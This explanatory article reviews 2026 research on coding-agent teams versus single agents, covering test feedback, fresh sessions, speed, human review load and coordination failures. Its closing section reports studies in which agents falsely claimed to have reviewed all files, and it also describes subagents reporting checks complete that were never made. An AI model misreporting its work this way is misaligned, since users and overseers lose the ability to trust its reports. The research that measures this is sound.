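An agent that writes its own tests builds its misunderstandings into them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes an agent that wrote web page layout software and passed every test it could see, but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two of the visible tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Another agent reversed the order of two values in a mail command to match a test it had written, although the correct standard was in its workspace.

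In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents build features in stages, only 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Among runs of the same task and stage, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so that test's result only weakly predicted whether the stage would pass the hidden tests.

Information from outside the agent is more useful, even in small amounts. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on the same project. Telling an agent that a request had failed verification, and allowing one repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

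On small repairs, *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that agents often kept working after the repair was done, rather than stopping too early. When the researchers asked an agent at its first passing test whether to submit, it chose to in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it continued, its repair already passed the hidden tests. A small repair leaves less to overlook than a whole program, which has many features that an agent may never try.

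### The gain shrinks with newer models

The team's average gain on the 16 hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute the decline to single agents checking more before they stop. GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone for 67 minutes on average, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. On atlas it passed 88% alone, and a team added only 2 points. The explanation doesn't fit GPT-6 Sol, which worked alone for 19 minutes and made fewer comparisons than GPT-5.6 Sol.

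The whole decline in the team's gain between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from five programs. On atlas, broot, gittype and skeema, the average gain fell from 21 points to 3. On quinn, it fell from +18.4 to −28.4 because of the module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. On the other eleven programs, the average gain rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points. Separating out the programs with the largest early gains exaggerates this contrast, and many of the figures come from a single run. But teams of newer agents may be gaining something other than extra checks. On atlas, broot, gittype and skeema, GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote 42 to 72% of the final code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's wrote none.

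The probe sentence hardly changed how much GPT-6 Sol checked, and GPT-6.1 Sol made about half as many comparisons when the sentence was included. The sentence didn't raise either model's score, but since neither model checked much more, this doesn't show whether more checking would have helped.

### Where the probe sentence fails

Lyu and colleagues also tried the probe sentence with GPT-5.6 Sol in dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek. On atlas, broot, gittype and skeema, the single agent averaged 60.9% without the sentence and 57.5% with it. In Codex, the same sentence had raised the average on these programs from 57% to 78%. The dsh figures come from one run per task, but they are reason enough not to expect the same gain in every product. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% and 91.7% on atlas in two runs without the sentence and 91.5% with it, so the improvement over the first run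 may not be due to the sentence.

A bigger limitation is that most software projects have no reference program to probe. On four hard NL2Repo-Bench libraries, Lyu and colleagues instead told a single agent to check every example in the written specification before it stopped. The average score fell from 61% to 34%. One run scored zero because the agent left two copies of the library in its folder, which prevented installation, but scores fell on all four libraries. Teams beat the ordinary single agent on three of the four, by 6 to 10 points, so on these libraries their advantage can't come from probing a reference program.

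Better feedback may still close the gap on such tasks. On sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries, Lyu and colleagues let agents run 93 of the 461 hidden tests and graded the agents' code on the other 368. One agent passed 86.7% of these, and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%. Without those 93 tests to run, single agents had averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%. This is only one library, but giving agents tests is a more direct way to measure the value of feedback than giving them an instruction they can carry out badly.

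### Starting again with an empty conversation

In runs that last many hours, a team may gain because each subagent starts with an empty context. Models lose accuracy in a long context, even when all the relevant information is still there. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this loss context rot.

To study such runs, Lyu and colleagues told the agents to continue each time they stopped. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent could work for up to 20 hours. A team usually had four hours because it spent money several times as fast, although one team ran for 8.5 hours. They also told the lead agent to use up to 20 subagents and give each its own module. Because the runs were expensive, they used only three tasks: delta, lightningcss and solar. They chose delta because it had shown the lowest single-agent score and the largest team gain, so its results probably overstate the usual effect.

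The table shows how many percentage points the team was ahead after the two had spent the same amount.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| delta | +8.7 | +10.3 |
| lightningcss | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| solar | −10.7 | −6.7 |

The results show a clear advantage for the team only on delta, where it was also much faster. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent needed between 20 and 47 hours, depending on the task, to spend as much as the team spent in four hours. On solar with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team did worse partly because its lead broke working code.

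The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent made almost no progress in the second half of its run on delta. It passed 706 of 949 tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20. By the sixth hour, its program matched the reference on all 34 examples supplied with the task. The agent then began to invent its own test cases, including 500 random ones produced by a generator, and spent most of its last six hours fixing the differences they revealed. It gave almost no attention to whole features that were failing hidden tests.

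The harness summarized the conversation 15 times to shorten it, and every summary recorded exactly which invented case the agent was working on, so forgetting wasn't the cause. The summaries kept the agent on a line of work that had stopped raising its score.

To test whether a fresh start helps, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways. In one, the agent kept its old conversation. In the other, an agent with an empty conversation took over the same files, and a new session replaced it every three hours, for 12 hours in all. After the first hour, the fresh session was ahead in all six combinations of task and model, but in five of them the lead was only about half a point, and the final scores were close.

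The exception was the GPT-6.1 Sol run on delta that got stuck on syntax highlighting, although only one of its 173 failing tests concerned highlighting. In the first hour, two fresh sessions compared 37 and 22 features with the reference program, while the resumed agent compared six. After that hour, the fresh sessions led the resumed agent by an average of 3.5 points, and they stayed clearly ahead.

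With GPT-6.1 Sol, these fresh sessions also caught up with the team on delta. After $153 of total spending, two chains of sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, compared with 90.1% for a team that built the program from the beginning and 82.5% for the agent with the old conversation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, every single-agent run on delta finished 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost, with or without fresh sessions.

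A new team that took over the single agent's code had no clear advantage over fresh single-agent sessions for the same money. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 2.3 points ahead on delta, 0.9 ahead on solar and 2.3 behind on lightningcss, all within the usual variation between runs. The new team raised the score sooner, but it was working on the same files as the single agent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining deficit on delta may be related to the code it inherited.

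### One file or twenty-two

On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. The team wrote 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines. The original has 76 files. The team's functions were also simpler, averaging about 15 branches compared with the single agent's 28. An agent can probably change one feature more easily when it doesn't have to work through the code for all the others.

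GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar difference on delta, where its single agent put 89% of the lines in one of five files and its team wrote 27 files. On lightningcss and solar, where the single agent divided the code on its own, the team led slightly on one and trailed on the other.

Lyu and colleagues didn't have agents build the same program in one file and in many with everything else the same, so this pattern could have another cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's team also checked much more of delta than the single agent did. Within an hour, the team had compared 74 of 85 features with the reference program, and the single agent had compared 31. By the end, the single agent passed 83% of the tests for features it had first compared in that hour, but only 67% for those it first compared after more than four hours. Earlier and wider checking could explain much of the team's lead even if the file structure had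 no effect.

Some results also count against the file explanation. On lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol's single agent again wrote one file, yet it scored about as well as the team. Lyu and colleagues ran 20 ProgramBench tasks with all three models, and the number of files a team wrote relative to the single agent barely correlated with the team's advantage in score (0.10).

The instruction to divide the work accounts for at most about a quarter of the team's lead. In separate four-hour runs on delta, Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent the team's instruction but no subagents. It averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for a team, so the instruction explains at most 3.5 of the 13.8 points. The rest could come from the structure of the code, the extra checking or the team's higher spending over the same four hours.

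In a controlled experiment on existing software, cleaner code saved agents work but didn't improve their results. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared agents on six pairs of projects, made so that both versions behaved the same way but one had messier code, with problems such as duplicated logic and long, deeply nested functions. In 660 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents passed the same share of tests on both versions. On the clean versions, they used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. Each task was a single change to a finished project, so the effect could be larger when an agent spends a day building on its own code.

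Agents' tendency to write one large file, which Yang and colleagues noticed when they introduced ProgramBench in May 2026, depends partly on the model. In the long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent wrote a median of 1 file and a team wrote 20. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the medians were 21 and 26. Opus 5.5, working alone in Claude Code, typically writes about 15. If dividing the code does raise scores, newer agents already get much of that benefit without a team.

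## Do parallel agents finish sooner?

Parallel agents usually don't finish sooner. Li and colleagues ran 354 programming tasks in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with subagents available and once without. The runs with subagents were slower on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

Codex ran GPT-5.4, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code ran Kimi K3, all at the highest reasoning effort. RepoZero supplied 150 tasks, in which an agent has to rewrite a Python package in JavaScript or a C library in Rust. Another 100 were small repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest came from ProgramBench (50), LoopsBench (28) and NL2Repo-Bench (26). The time limit on ProgramBench was 40 minutes.

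Each cell below gives the average running time and the share of tasks fully solved, first without subagents and then with them.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.5 → 5.1 min, 71 → 71% | 17.5 → 27.8 min, 83 → 59% | 11.5 → 12.3 min, 77 → 59% |
| RepoZero | 6.3 → 7.2 min, 40 → 41% | 29.0 → 39.3 min, 43 → 27% | 17.1 → 19.3 min, 37 → 39% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 9.4 → 9.9 min, 35 → 58% | 34.3 → 39.0 min, 58 → 65% | 18.4 → 24.4 min, 58 → 46% |
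| ProgramBench | 23.4 → 24.9 min, 0 → 0% | 38.7 → 38.9 min, 0 → 0% | 40.1 → 39.9 min, 0 → 0% |
| LoopsBench | 17.7 → 18.8 min, 21 → 25% | 74.8 → 91.5 min, 7 → 21% | 52.7 → 55.8 min, 25 → 25% |

Kimi Code on ProgramBench is the one exception, but the difference is 0.2 minutes and most of the runs hit the time limit. Over all 354 tasks, subagents made Kimi Code about 8% slower, Codex 9% and Claude Code 29%. They also raised token use to 1.41 times the single-agent level in Claude Code, 2.36 times in Kimi Code and 3.31 times in Codex.

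The extra time and tokens brought little benefit overall. With subagents, Claude Code solved 42 fewer tasks and Kimi Code 19 fewer, and both declines are too large to put down to chance. Codex solved eight more, which could be chance. Claude Code's score on LoopsBench rose from 7.1% to 21.4%, but this is a change from two solved tasks to six. No task was solved only without subagents, but if subagents made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

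### Larger programs gain more

On the four benchmarks that involve building or extending whole programs, the effect of subagents on the share of tests passed improves as the programs get larger. Averaged over the three products, subagents lowered the share by 8.29 percentage points on RepoZero, which has the smallest programs, and raised it by 4.31 points on LoopsBench, where the original code averages about 26,800 lines per task.

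| Change in tests passed (points) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

The averages make the trend look more reliable than it is. Nearly all of the loss on RepoZero comes from Claude Code, and only Codex improves at every step. The benchmarks also differ in ways other than size. Still, all three products passed more tests with subagents on LoopsBench, and none did on SWE-bench Verified, where there is little work to divide.

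### Where the time goes

Teams take longer mainly because they do more work in total. Outside SWE-bench Verified, runs with subagents executed about two to ten times as many commands as runs without them. On RepoZero, Claude Code executed 23 commands per task without subagents and 232 with them. If a team does w times as much work as one agent, and on average g of its agents are busy at once, it takes about w/g times as long, so two agents that together do twice the work of one save no time.

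In the DNA tool example, four agents were expected to take 25 minutes instead of 45. Suppose the lead agent also spends 6 minutes planning and writing assignments, and each subagent spends 5 minutes reading the file reader's code before it starts. The parts don't quite fit, so joining them takes 10 minutes instead of 5, and another subagent then spends 8 minutes reviewing the result. The team now needs 49 minutes, although the three commands still take only 10 minutes to write.

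Li and colleagues also measured when the subagents were at work. The first three rows are medians.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent starts | 4% into the run | 22% | 26% |
| Two or more subagents work at once | 24% of the run | 53% | 16% |
| Last subagent ends | 83% into the run | 100% | 94% |
| Runs whose subagents never overlapped | 24% | 2% | 3% |

A Codex lead can start a subagent with a single assignment, before it has planned the rest of the task, so it delegates almost immediately. But it delegates little, and usually finishes the job without subagents. The peak number of subagents working at once averaged between one and three, depending on the benchmark and difficulty, and in a quarter of all runs no two subagents worked at the same time. These figures leave out the lead's own work alongside a subagent, so they understate how much Codex did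 in parallel.

Claude Code's lead agent has to write a script before any subagent can start, which takes the first fifth of a typical run. After that, Claude Code keeps more agents busy for longer than the other two products. On hard LoopsBench tasks, it started an average of 134 subagents per task, with up to about 25 working at once. Many of its scripts start new subagents in later stages to review the work, and the run can't end until they finish. This is probably part of why Claude Code slowed down more than the other two products despite having the most overlap between agents.

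Kimi Code explores and divides the task before sending out a batch of subagents. Its lead agent then waits for all of them to return, as it did in the seqtk run. For 84% of a typical run, at most one subagent was working.

### When subagents did save time

Runs that fail early lower the average time, so an average over all runs doesn't measure speed alone. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 366 cases in which a product solved the task both with and without subagents. The run with subagents was faster in 102 of them, and at least 20% faster in 46. Most of the 366 cases must come from SWE-bench Verified and RepoZero, which supplied 250 of the 354 tasks and have the least work to divide among agents, so these results are weak evidence about large programs. Each setup also had only one run per task, so some of the 46 may have been faster by chance.

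To find out what goes right, the researchers read 131 pairs of runs in which subagents had helped. In some pairs, the run with subagents had a better result. In others, its result was at least as good and took at least 20% less time. The clearest example of saving time is justext, a library that extracts the main text from web pages. Kimi Code's lead agent wrote the core algorithm, which was the hardest part, and divided the delivery files and checks into separate pieces for eight subagents. It then combined all eight results before the final tests. The run took 468 seconds, compared with 734 for one agent alone, and both versions passed every test.

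Subagents also improved the quality of the program in some of these runs. In one, Codex's lead and a subagent each built a version of Halite, a programming game, and the lead combined the better parts. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program failed to build. In others, a subagent discovered a fact that led to a correction in the lead's code. Because the researchers picked these pairs for their good outcomes, the examples can't show how often the same arrangement fails.

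The time result doesn't hold for every model. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Codex teams running GPT-5.6 Sol finished NL2Repo-Bench libraries about eight minutes sooner than one agent. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol took almost three times as long as GPT-5.4, so its teams had more work to divide. This could explain the difference between the models, but nobody has tested it. On ProgramBench, the teams built by Samway and colleagues scored higher than one agent but took longer.

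Agents can also save time without dividing the task. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model had to improve a program that classifies the nodes of a network, and an automatic scorer graded every attempt. One agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes scored about five points higher after 6 hours, using the same 12 agent-hours as the single agent's longer run. They gained by trying two approaches at once on a task with a reliable score.

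### What a deadline does to the results

A time limit distorts both the times and the scores. A run stopped at 40 minutes is recorded as taking 40 minutes, whether it needed one more minute or three more hours. The ProgramBench times for Claude Code and Kimi Code are therefore almost meaningless as a measure of speed.

Their scores there are just as uninformative, because forty minutes was too short for Claude Code and Kimi Code to finish a program that would build. Claude Code passed 1.8% of the tests without subagents and 0.5% with them, and Kimi Code passed 1.5% and 1.7%. Codex, which usually finished well before the limit, passed 53.5% and 58.3%. The models weren't that far apart in ability. In a comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Opus 5 almost solved 37% of ProgramBench tasks and Kimi K3 17.5%.

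When the tests need a complete program, a time limit also hurts a team more than a single agent, because the team combines its parts late. The most common failure Li and colleagues identified was running out of time after starting too many subagents. Without the time limit, their teams would probably have scored higher but taken even longer.

In DeepSeek's preliminary test on ProgramBench, the team's advantage depended on the deadline. After one hour, a team scored 13.6% and one agent 12.8%, but their best scores at any deadline were 30.0% and 20.4%. The team spent more than the single agent in the same amount of time, so some of its later gain may come from the extra spending.

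Short deadlines can favor a team when each part of the task is scored separately. This is how GPT-5.6 Sol's teams took their early lead on NL2Repo-Bench. It also helps if the agents know about the deadline. In the seqtk run, Kimi Code's lead agent assumed that its subagents had two hours, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. For their long runs, Lyu and colleagues warned the agents at the start that a program that doesn't build scores zero, and reported the remaining time whenever an agent stopped.

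### The person who reads the code

A shorter run helps most when a developer is waiting for it, but many developers now do other work in the meantime. The 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* typically had three sessions open, and they started extra ones mainly to fill the time while an agent worked. A developer with other work to do loses little when a run takes 40 minutes instead of 30, but still has to check the code at the end.

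A developer's review can cancel most of the benefit of writing code faster. Suppose an agent writes a change in 40 minutes and a developer needs an hour to review it. A team that writes twice as fast gets the first change approved after 80 minutes instead of 100. Over an eight-hour day, though, the team gets no more changes approved and only lengthens the review queue, because the developer can review at most eight changes and one agent can already write twelve.

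Willison called his own reviewing speed the "natural bottleneck" in October 2025, when he could review and merge only one significant change at a time. He found that he could run other jobs alongside it if they needed little review, such as research, which produces no code to keep, and small maintenance jobs, which carry little risk. He could also check code faster when it followed his own detailed specification, since he had already decided what it should do and how. By April 2026 he could set four agents to work on four problems, but he was "wiped out" by 11 a.m. (*Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, 2026).

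The same limit appears across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The study covers AI coding in general, not teams of agents, but it shows the effect of producing code faster.

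Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. AI-written changes took about 3% less time than others to go from the first recorded code to a pull request. They then waited 15% longer for a first human review and took 20% longer to go from that review to approval. These comparisons adjust for the author, the month and the size of the change, but AI-written changes may still have been harder to review in other ways.

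The company kept up mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Among changes that received a review with written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. Saving ten minutes of an agent's time would not noticeably shorten that wait.

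In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison admits that he too no longer reads every line his agents write, even for production software. He treats their code like a service from another team in a large company, which he would inspect only if it caused trouble. He is uneasy about this because each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

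So far the company has seen no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Its developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects and code that is hard to maintain. It is also unclear whether automated review relieves the people who still review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, did not support the idea that reviewing with AI removes the difficulty of the higher volume. Busy reviewers may be more likely to use AI in the first place, so the survey can't show whether AI helps them.

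Better tools for supervising agents help people get through more work. The *ParallelPilot* dashboard shows what each agent is doing and which ones need an answer. In an experiment with 16 developers, it raised the number of short coding tasks completed per hour by 63%. The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or success in correcting them.

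## What goes wrong when several agents write code at once?

Several agents can each write reasonable code and still produce a program that doesn't work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, warned about this in June 2025 in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article argued that every edit contains decisions the agent never states, such as which style to follow or how to treat an unusual input. Agents that work separately make these decisions differently, and one of them then has to combine code built on conflicting assumptions.

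In Yan's example, two subagents build a copy of the video game Flappy Bird, one making the moving background and the other the bird. The first misreads its assignment and draws something like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the whole request and the lead agent's conversation would clear up the misreading. But the bird and the background could still come out in different styles, because neither subagent sees what the other is drawing. Yan therefore advised developers to use a single agent, with a second model to condense its history when the conversation gets too long. Yan thought that letting agents talk things over wouldn't help much, because the models of 2025 were not good enough at it.

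Yan offered this as a lesson from building products and gave no measurements. Researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP published a direct test seven months later.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks for pairs of agents, based on 12 open-source projects. Each task consists of two small features for the same project, with an average of 52 changed lines per feature. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint version containing all of them and checking that it passed every test. But the features usually touch the same code, and in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted.

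Each agent receives only its own feature and works on its own copy of the project. It can't see the other agent's files, but it can message the other agent at any time, and the harness adds the message to that agent's next prompt. When both agents have finished, the evaluation software merges their changes, using a small model to clean up trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the hidden tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features by itself.

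| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Khatua and colleagues also give lower figures for this loss, 30% in the abstract and 41% when they weight every difficulty level equally.

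On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Success would fall somewhat even with perfect coordination if each added agent also meant another feature that had to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a 69% success rate with two agents would imply 57% with three and 47% with four, so the measured drop is steeper than the added features alone would produce.

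Letting paired agents message each other made almost no difference to their success rate, which was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, although some models spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages reduced merge conflicts, because agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines. Conflicts occurred in 29% of cases when the first message contained a plan, and in about 51% otherwise.

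Agents that avoid editing the same lines can still disagree about what the code should do. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups the items in a list. The function is part of Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. One option would make the grouping distinguish capital letters, and the other would reverse its order. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent planned for the grouping to ignore capitals by default. To avoid a conflict, the second added the same option to its own version, but told the first that the grouping would distinguish capitals by default. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. Yan had warned about unstated decisions, but in this case the second agent stated its decision and the first didn't react.

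The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but didn't take it into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent announced a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported it complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. Because the agents work on separate copies of the code, each has only its partner's word that a change exists, which makes these failures harder to catch.

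### Newer models and a lead agent

The gap was much smaller when the benchmark's developers ran it with GPT-5.5 in May 2026. According to their website, CooperBench (2026), one agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two agents of equal standing on 51%. These agents ran in Codex and could fetch each other's code through git, so the newer model may not fully explain the smaller gap.

Fetching code also changed how the pairs succeeded. The two agents submitted different changes that merged cleanly in only 13% of tasks. Their changes were identical in 32% and conflicted in 56%, and when they conflicted, the evaluation software used only the first agent's code. Most of the successes must therefore have come from tasks in which one agent's copy contained both features.

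Putting one agent in charge of joining the code helped more. The lead built one feature, merged in the other agent's work and tested the result. These teams succeeded on 61% of tasks. They took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent, and the lead typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished. The agents could usually build the features but sometimes failed to join them. In 87% of the failed tasks, none of the tests could run, mostly because the submitted changes didn't apply or the code couldn't be imported.

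The teams also shared a task list and notes, and both seem to help. On a sample of 50 tasks, the full team solved 31. Without the task list it solved 20 of 48, and without the notes it solved 15 of 46. CooperBench published no token counts, so the number of tokens needed for the team's extra five percentage points is unknown.

Pairs running Claude Opus 4.6 still did badly. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that, on 47 of the tasks, one agent using this model solved 26 and two agents of equal standing solved 13. They excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. Broken tasks can distort the scores of both single agents and pairs, so they cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on which arrangement did better.

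### 804 coordination failures

CooperBench deliberately assigns two agents to the same code. Li and colleagues instead studied what happens when a lead agent divides the work itself. They read all 1,062 runs with subagents from their comparison of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. They found 804 instances of failed coordination in 650 of the runs and sorted the instances into four groups.

| Group | Share | What goes wrong | Most common pattern |
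|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 33.2% | Agents change the same files or the same computer settings without coordinating | One agent overwrites part of the finished program that another wrote (120 instances) |
| Running and joining subagents | 29.0% | The lead manages its subagents badly after starting them | A subagent's run ends before its work is complete (128) |
| Dividing the task | 28.5% | The lead hands out work badly or leaves some of it unassigned | The lead starts so many subagents that too little time is left for essential work (154) |
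| Shared information | 9.3% | Agents lack facts or requirements that they need | A replacement subagent starts over without the findings of the previous attempt (25) |

The products fail in different ways. In Codex, where the lead keeps working in the same folder as its subagents, uncoordinated file edits made up 63% of the instances. In Claude Code, which starts far more subagents, 40% of the instances involved an uneven division of work, usually too much effort on side investigations.

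Agents can also interfere with each other outside the program's own files. While Claude Code was rebuilding clog-cli, a tool that writes release notes, two subagents used the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`, for their test data. One replaced the other's files, and the second continued testing on the wrong data without detecting the change. Another subagent replaced the computer's copy of git, so every later check that used git ran the altered version.

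Missing information caused fewer of the failures, and some of these were easy to repair. When Kimi Code rebuilt a Python library for handling files, one subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, but the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine failures in the first joint test, which the lead agent had to fix.

These counts measure how often coordination went wrong, whether or not it ruined the program. In one Codex run, a subagent replaced the main source file with a version that had a different layout, but the lead noticed, reconciled the two versions and passed the official test. Time limits probably raise the counts, since without them no subagent would be cut off by a deadline. Two people labeled each run separately and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is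 the agreement expected by chance.

### Twenty subagents and one deadline

In the seqtk run, Kimi Code's lead agent divided the work sensibly but misjudged the deadline. It gave each of the 20 subagents the interface of the shared file reader and told them to compare their commands with the reference program. It planned to combine the code and do the final testing itself, but it was still waiting for the whole batch of subagents to finish when time ran out.

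By then, only two subagents had reported back, though five others had saved code for their commands. The program built, but some of its commands were missing. The subagent responsible for `seq`, which transforms sequences, never wrote the code for it, so a test of that command returned "unrecognized command". The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

The result was 21%, still far above the 1.7% that Kimi Code averaged with subagents on ProgramBench. Sharing one folder may have helped, since code saved in separate worktrees would have stayed unmerged. A lead agent that checked the folder after half an hour could have seen which commands were missing and written the most important ones itself.

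In other runs, the agents spent their time on research. On tailspin, a tool that highlights log files, Kimi Code used 17 subagents to study how the original behaved and none to write code. The lead waited for their reports and was still planning when time ran out, and the result passed none of the 785 tests. Claude Code had the same problem on tailspin. It investigated ten areas, then started more subagents to criticize the findings. Meanwhile, its lead began writing the program but never got it to build.

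### One edit that breaks another feature

A team that divides its files cleanly can still break its own program, because some code handles every input. Lyu and colleagues saw this on solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. The lead of a GPT-5.6 Sol team added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line contains such a string, so the compiler now rejected valid programs that imported other files. The lead then ran 27 checks, but none caught the mistake because each used a one-line program.

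At the end, the single agent's compiler passed 434 tests that the team's compiler failed. The team's compiler had passed 138 of these earlier, but stopped passing them while only the lead was writing code. It had never passed the other 296. Breaking working code therefore explains only about a third of these failures. Two further team runs on solar also lost to the single agent mostly on tests they had never passed.

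No subagent was editing at the time, so this wasn't a conflict between two agents' edits. Single agents made the same kind of mistake in their long runs. Among the breaks that Lyu and colleagues could explain, this kind of mistake caused 15 of 22 in team runs and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 team cases, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the new code rejected.

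Teams broke their programs more often than single agents did, and more tests failed when that happened. Their scores had more temporary drops, in which at least five tests failed and most later passed again. Two of 30 team runs also ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because if two of the 68 runs failed at random, both would be team runs about one time in five. A likely reason teams broke their programs more often is that a team's lead edits code it didn't write and may not know which inputs that code has to accept.

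The opposite problem arises when two parts need a connection and no agent has the job of building it. Lyu and colleagues had a team rebuild the interpreter for the Lua programming language. The lead wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of these libraries, for debugging and for pausing functions, need access to the call stack, the interpreter's record of the functions now running, but no agent provided it. A single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests depended on this access. The comparison used only one run per arrangement, but the missing access resembles the rounding rule that Destefanis and Aste's teams never settled, which was also outside every agent's part.

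Li and colleagues found only 16 instances of unassigned work among their 804, but a single one can make a whole program fail. When Kimi Code rebuilt a library called verifiers, it assigned its five subagents the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the examples and a simulated client. None of them was assigned the core module, and the library passed no tests.

### Claims of work that nobody did

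A lead agent usually learns what its subagents did from their reports, and the user learns it from the lead's report. Such reports are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems or to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files fit within each model's context. The researchers checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

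Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 review runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the other half, using six Claude and GPT models. Runs with subagents were more likely to cover every file, but the reviews that remained incomplete were no more honest. Depending on the model, 83 to 100% of them falsely claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Among the incomplete reviews by Claude models, a larger share were misleading with subagents than without.

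One plausible cause is that the lead agent repeats its subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do this, in documentation that Smyth and colleagues cite. The exact rates probably don't carry over to everyday work, because the researchers chose large, scattered sets of files after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably. The tasks also involved reviewing code and documents, not writing programs. A harness already records every file that its agents open, so it could use that record to check their claims about which files they covered.

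### Which remedies work?

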